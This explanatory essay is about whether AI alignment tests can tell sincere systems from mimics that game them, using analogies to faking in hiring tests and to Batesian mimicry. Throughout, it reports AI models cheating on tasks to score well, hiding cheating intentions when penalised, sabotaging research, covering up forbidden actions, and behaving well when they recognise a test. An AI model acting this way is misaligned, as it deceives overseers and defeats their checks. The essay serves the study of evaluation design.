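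Training methods selected for their benchmark scores can also work in new situations, at least for faults that the benchmarks measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on publicly available safety benchmarks. For ten faults, including deception and flattery, the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

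### Training against scheming

Good results from training against deception itself are especially hard to interpret, because a model can avoid a penalty on visible deception either by not deceiving or by hiding its deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues examined whether deliberative alignment can stop models from scheming. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a model may appear aligned while pursuing subversive goals, for example by deliberately underperforming.

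OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had earlier reported that penalizing a model for thinking about cheating left most of the cheating in place and led the model to hide its intentions. Other anti-scheming training may not have the same effect, but the result means that a fall in visible scheming can't show whether the training worked.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about alignment training. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes that this training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

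Some results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest the same thing. Sonnet 4 sabotaged a rival's research much more often in a story where the AI had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers about what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Some of the good conduct seems to belong to a character that the model doesn't always play. This isn't mimicry, since the model learns nothing from the change of name about who is grading it, but the conduct still fails to carry over.

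Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the successes, because Kutasov's team found that some methods carry over much better than others, and most of what developers have tried may be among the worse ones. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Tests of good conduct evidently hadn't ruled out this behavior.

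### What a low cheating rate can't tell us

Advanced AI models differ widely in how often they cheat, which suggests that heavy training doesn't inevitably produce models that cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests of AI agents in 25 scenarios where an agent could get a high score without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

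Developers presumably trained all of these models with a lot of reinforcement learning, so training pressure alone doesn't make frequent, visible cheating unavoidable. But the models also differ in size, training tasks and safety training, and the ranking doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

The ranking also changes with the test. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two other Google models do best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a similar lack of consistency among OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The rankings from any two alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.11, which is more than chance would produce but too little to predict a model's result on one test from its result on another.

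Even the lowest cheating rates could result in a lot of misconduct. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities like those in the test would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

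A low rate can also come from skill at recognizing tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise cheats at some fixed rate. Then

measured rate = (1 − t) × h × d

where t is the fraction of test scenarios it recognizes, h is how often it cheats in the others, and d is the fraction of its cheating that the evaluator detects. A mimic that recognizes 96% of the scenarios, cheats in 40% of the rest and gets caught half the time has a measured rate of 0.8%. So does a system that never thinks about tests, cheats 0.8% of the time and always gets caught. In ordinary use, the mimic could cheat fifty times as often as the other system. These numbers are invented, and nothing in Gray Swan's results suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is such a mimic, but the measured rate alone couldn't rule it out.

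Imperfect detection is a problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, but treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful for finding out why it behaved well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

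A high cheating rate is ambiguous too. A mimic whose goal is to pass a task's automatic check will cheat, while one whose goal is to impress the people studying it will not, so the two would appear at opposite ends of Gray Swan's ranking. Gray Swan regards cheating on minor tasks as a sign of more serious misbehavior when the stakes are higher. But the version of Claude that Anthropic trained on flawed tasks did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading.

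## Testing better instead of selecting harder

The argument's first premise, that mimics and sincere systems look alike, concerns only the behavior the evaluator observes. In the earlier example, if someone cut the wire between the button and the lamp, the system that wanted light would have no reason to keep pressing, while the one that wanted button presses would continue. An evaluator worried about mimics can likewise look for a test on which mimics and sincere systems behave differently, instead of raising the pass mark on her current test.

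### A stricter cut-off or a second test

In the earlier pool, 10% of applicants are mimics, who score half a point higher on average than sincere candidates, and both groups' scores are equally spread out. At a cut-off of 2, mimics make up 25% of those who pass. If the firm adds a test, unrelated to the first, that 80% of sincere candidates and 40% of mimics pass, the mimics' share falls to 14%, because the new test halves the ratio of mimics to sincere candidates.

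The second test also reduces the number of people accepted by about 30%. The firm could have accepted equally few by raising the original cut-off from 2 to about 2.15, but the mimics' share would then have risen slightly, to 26%.

Ten tests like the second one would divide the odds of a mimic by about 1,000, but only if they were independent, meaning that a mimic who passed one was no more likely than other mimics to pass the next. Suppose 100 mimics and 100 sincere candidates take the first of these tests. Forty mimics and 80 sincere candidates pass, so the share of mimics drops from 50% to 33%. If the next test is independent, it leaves 16 mimics and 64 sincere candidates, and the share drops to 20%. But if the 40 mimics passed because they understand tests of this kind, all of them may pass the next one too. That would leave 40 mimics and 64 sincere candidates, and the share would rise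 to 38%, because only sincere candidates failed.

### Keeping a test out of training

A test can also lose its value if developers train on it. The online essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned system, meaning one that shares the developer's aims. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change would make any failing misaligned system pass.

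If the developer penalizes failure during training, training will probably make that small change. A system that passes then has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as if there were no test. The developer could instead save the test for the end, discard any system that fails and start again with another idea. A system that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned. With these figures, 18% of runs pass, so the developer needs five or six runs on average.

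The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the same sentence and offers a million pounds for a translation, so people who don't speak French look it up.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts that training on a test usually makes it a worse test, but points out that it might also make aligned systems more common. As with cut-offs, passing multiplies the odds that a system is aligned by the pass rate of aligned systems divided by that of misaligned ones. In the example, this ratio is 9 if the developer saves the test for the end. Training on the test might reduce it to 1, so passing would give no evidence of alignment. But if the training also raised the proportion of aligned systems from 10% to 60%, then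 60% of the systems that passed would be aligned, compared with 50% if the test were saved. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, before a system's values have settled and before it is capable enough to get around the test.

In the experiments on training for good conduct, researchers used evaluations they hadn't trained on to tell whether a method had improved conduct or only test results.

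The reply also objects that a developer's attempts aren't independent, since the same people come up with all the ideas. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the developer's ideas work and that none do. If the first system passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten systems fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has about a 19% chance, because the failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. A developer who keeps retraining until something passes should trust the result less the more attempts it takes.

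Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Developers who use the results to choose their next training idea are selecting on the test, though much less efficiently than an algorithm that adjusts every parameter to improve the score. The original essay notes that this kind of overfitting happens but is a much smaller problem in practice.

### Forced choices, warnings and second opinions

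Employers have tried to make their tests harder to fake. On an ordinary personality test, an applicant can agree with every favorable statement. On a forced-choice test, she has to choose which of two statements describes her better, such as "I finish work early" or "I stay calm under criticism." If the two are equally flattering, it is harder for her to tell which answer will make her look better.

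*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) combined studies that had matched ordinary and forced-choice versions of a test. Faking raised scores by 0.75 standard deviations on the ordinary versions and by 0.41 on the forced-choice ones. For traits the situation made desirable, the increases were 0.99 and 0.61. The two formats had similar validity overall, but forced-choice scores were more valid when people faked.

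An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), found that higher stakes raised forced-choice scores by only 0.06 on average. But an average over all traits can hide faking. On many forced-choice tests, an applicant who chooses the orderly statement over the friendly one gains on orderliness and loses on friendliness, so her average barely changes. The same meta-analysis found larger increases for traits relevant to the job.

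This dependence between scores causes problems even when everyone is honest. Someone who is both very orderly and very friendly may make the same choices as someone who is neither. *It's All Relative*, which analyzes 49 samples, describes how such dependence distorts comparisons between people, though its extent varies considerably from test to test. A smaller average increase also matters less to a firm that ranks applicants than to one with a fixed pass mark, because an increase that everyone shares doesn't change the ranking.

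Warning applicants not to fake is cheaper. *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 30 studies and found that warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations. If faking raises scores by 0.75 standard deviations, an average warning would remove about two-fifths of that. The best warnings, which targeted people's ability, motivation and opportunity to fake, reduced it by 0.36. But warnings worked least well in recruitment settings, where employers need them, and results varied so much that Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some settings.

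Other employers add a different source of evidence. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by the test publisher Hogrefe, suggests retests, structured interviews or reference checks when a result looks too good. It also recommends questions with checkable answers, such as how many hours of overtime the applicant worked last month. Among Peterson's students, adding an ability test reduced the share of fakers only modestly. An interview may be less independent than it seems, because it too rewards skill at reading the evaluator. A reference from a former colleague, by contrast, draws on months of behavior that the applicant didn't stage for this employer.

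### Applicants with a language model

Applicants can now ask a language model for help. *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023) compared students' answers to personality tests with those of four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given a job description and asked for ideal answers. According to Hogrefe, in this study and a follow-up, the models generally produced more desirable profiles than people who had been told to fake. The models did less well on integrity, and forced-choice questions were harder for both models and people. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison and found that ChatGPT didn't consistently beat the human fakers. All of these models are well behind current ones.

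Help from AI could change what a faked score means. Faking well without help takes skill at working out what an employer wants, which seems to be useful at work too. Someone who copies a model's answers doesn't demonstrate that skill. If every applicant did this, scores would bunch together and the test would hardly rank anyone. If only some did, they would take top places from honest applicants. The second case seems closer to the present, since Hogrefe cites surveys in which 29% to 38% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for recruitment assessments.

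### Why poor mimics survive in nature

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species gains protection by resembling one that predators avoid, as many hoverflies resemble wasps. Some hoverflies are excellent copies, but many are easy to recognize as flies, and even the poor copies are protected. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* describes a 1935 study in which laboratory-reared birds at first attacked wasps and their imitators enthusiastically. After meeting a wasp, they also avoided fairly crude imitations.

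A bird that sees a striped insect has to weigh a meal against a sting. If a sting is as bad as a meal is good, the bird should attack whenever the insect is more likely to be a fly than a wasp. If a sting is nine times as bad, it should attack only if it is more than 90% sure the insect is a fly, so a fly is safe if it looks just over 10% likely to be a wasp. Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, used a model of this kind to show that selection for a closer resemblance can fade beyond a certain point. This happens if attacking the dangerous species does a lot of harm, or if the mimic is rare or has little food value.

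Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested how the severity of punishment affected 30 staff and students at a British university. Participants saw blue and yellow patterns on a screen, gaining a point for attacking a harmless one and losing a point for attacking a dangerous one. Attacking a dangerous pattern also brought either a mild electric shock or a vibration. Harmless patterns could look less like the dangerous ones and still avoid attack when the punishment was a shock rather than a vibration. The evidence from animals is weaker. An experiment with great tits found a difference in the expected direction, but it wasn't statistically significant, and a study of salamanders found no relationship between how poisonous a species was and how closely its mimics resembled it.

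The value of the prey may also matter. Penney, Hassall and Skevington (2012) found in *A comparative analysis of the evolution of imperfect mimicry* that small hoverflies can remain poor mimics because selection on them is weak.

Predators may also never learn to tell mimics from the animals they imitate, because learning means risking a sting. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* (McLean and Herberstein, 2021) recorded the walking paths of Australian ants, their spider and insect mimics, and other small animals. A statistical classifier trained on all three groups correctly classified 74% of the mimics as prey, but it also mistook 47% of real ants for prey. A classifier trained without any mimics, like a predator that avoids anything doubtful, classified 56% of the mimics as prey and mistook only 3% of the ants. Simulated predators that learned as they hunted attacked over 70% of mimics when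 mimics made up a third of all prey, but only 58% when mimics made up a twentieth.

For a developer, a sincere system corresponds to the wasp because it is what mimics imitate. If discarding a sincere system would waste an expensive training run, a developer may accept anything that looks plausible, and crude mimics will get through. If mimics are rare, the developer also has few examples to learn from.

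A developer who rejects systems on slight suspicion will catch more mimics. In nature, predators that are this strict favor closer copies, because the flies that escape them have offspring that resemble the survivors. A developer who trains on each rejection could also end up with closer mimics. The risk is lower if the developer discards rejected systems and starts again, which is another reason to keep some tests out of training.

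### Choosing at random among the good options

If no better test is available, an evaluator can limit how much she relies on the one she has. She can give the score less weight, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, or she can stop always choosing the highest scorer. Jessica Taylor proposed a version of the second idea, called quantilization, in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

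This comes with a guarantee. If the base distribution gives an action probability p(a), the quantilizer chooses that action with probability at most p(a)/q. As long as harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / q

MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that choosing at random from the top 10% is, on average, at most ten times as harmful as choosing from the base distribution.

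Suppose a pool of 1,000 applicants contains one embezzler, and that quality and the evaluator's error again have equal variances.

| How the firm chooses | Average quality of the person hired | Highest possible chance of hiring the embezzler |
|---|---|---|
| At random from everyone | 0 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 10% |
| The top scorer | 2.3 | 100% |

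The last column assumes the worst case, in which the embezzler knows exactly how to get the highest score. In that case, choosing from the top 1% loses about a fifth of the gain in quality but cuts the risk by nine-tenths.

*when to use quantilization*, an online essay, explains why no other method offers a better guarantee. Any rule that makes an action much more likely than it is under the base distribution will fail badly if that action carries the hidden harm. Among rules with the same limit on how much more likely they can make any action, quantilization achieves the highest expected score. The essay also describes cases where quantilization is the wrong choice. The evaluator may as well take the top-scoring option if hidden losses are small at worst, and she should choose from the base distribution if higher scores bring little real benefit.

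The guarantee is useful only if mimics are rare to begin with. If 10% of applicants are embezzlers, choosing from the top 10% guarantees nothing, since everyone in that group could be one. In the comments on the essay, a reader raises the case of teachers paid according to their students' test results. The author replies that if all the teachers exploit the measure as far as they can, there may be no limit on how much of their performance is counterfeit.

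Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If harm requires three unusual choices in a row, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% each time could make that sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that lowering q increases the risk but may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

Best-of-N sampling, in which a grader picks one of a model's N answers, is close to quantilization. An answer can win only if it is among the N, so it becomes at most N times as likely as before. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, larger N increasingly favored candidates whose scores were too optimistic. Choosing at random among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones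 more likely to win, helped modestly, but no single setting was best on both of the paper's measures for every type of grader error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results from a method that tunes how much to trust the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers the grader is uncertain about, which works if the grader is more uncertain about strange answers than typical ones.

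*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) estimates how selective an evaluator can safely be when errors have thick tails. Even if the score has a 0.9 correlation with the true goal, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates may be unwise. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%.

### What a passed alignment assessment is worth

Developers use alignment assessments to find out whether a model has the aims they intended, but models can often tell that they are being tested. Stanford HAI's *large language models just want be liked* describes a study in which language models answered personality questions. After a handful of questions, every model recognized that it was taking a psychological survey, and the models tended to give answers that would make people like them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa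 and Bunji, 2026) proposes making models choose between equally desirable answers, a remedy that employers have tried. This may improve a questionnaire, but it is harder to apply to a test of what a model does when it has access to a company's files.

The value of a pass depends on the test's sensitivity, the proportion of misaligned models that it catches. *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. If a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a mimic, and sincere models always pass, then a pass lowers that chance to 0.25% at 99% sensitivity, but only to 9% at 60%.

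A test is less sensitive when mimics can recognize it. If a test catches 99% of mimics that don't recognize it, but mimics recognize it 90% of the time and then behave well, it catches only about 10% of mimics overall. A pass then reduces the chance of a mimic from 20% to about 18%, so the test is hardly worth running.

A sincere model may recognize the test just as often as a mimic, so recognition doesn't show that a model is a mimic. It only makes good behavior less informative, and bad behavior usually remains stronger evidence. If sincere models fail the same test 1% of the time, a failure raises the chance that a model is a mimic from 20% to about 71%. This figure is too high if sincere models sometimes misbehave because they recognize the scenario as fiction and think their actions have no consequences.

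Adding more scenarios of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others, like the 40 mimics that passed both tests. A thousand passes may then provide little more evidence than one. Developers can learn more from evidence that would fail for different reasons, such as conduct in real use, or experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader and check whether its behavior changes too.
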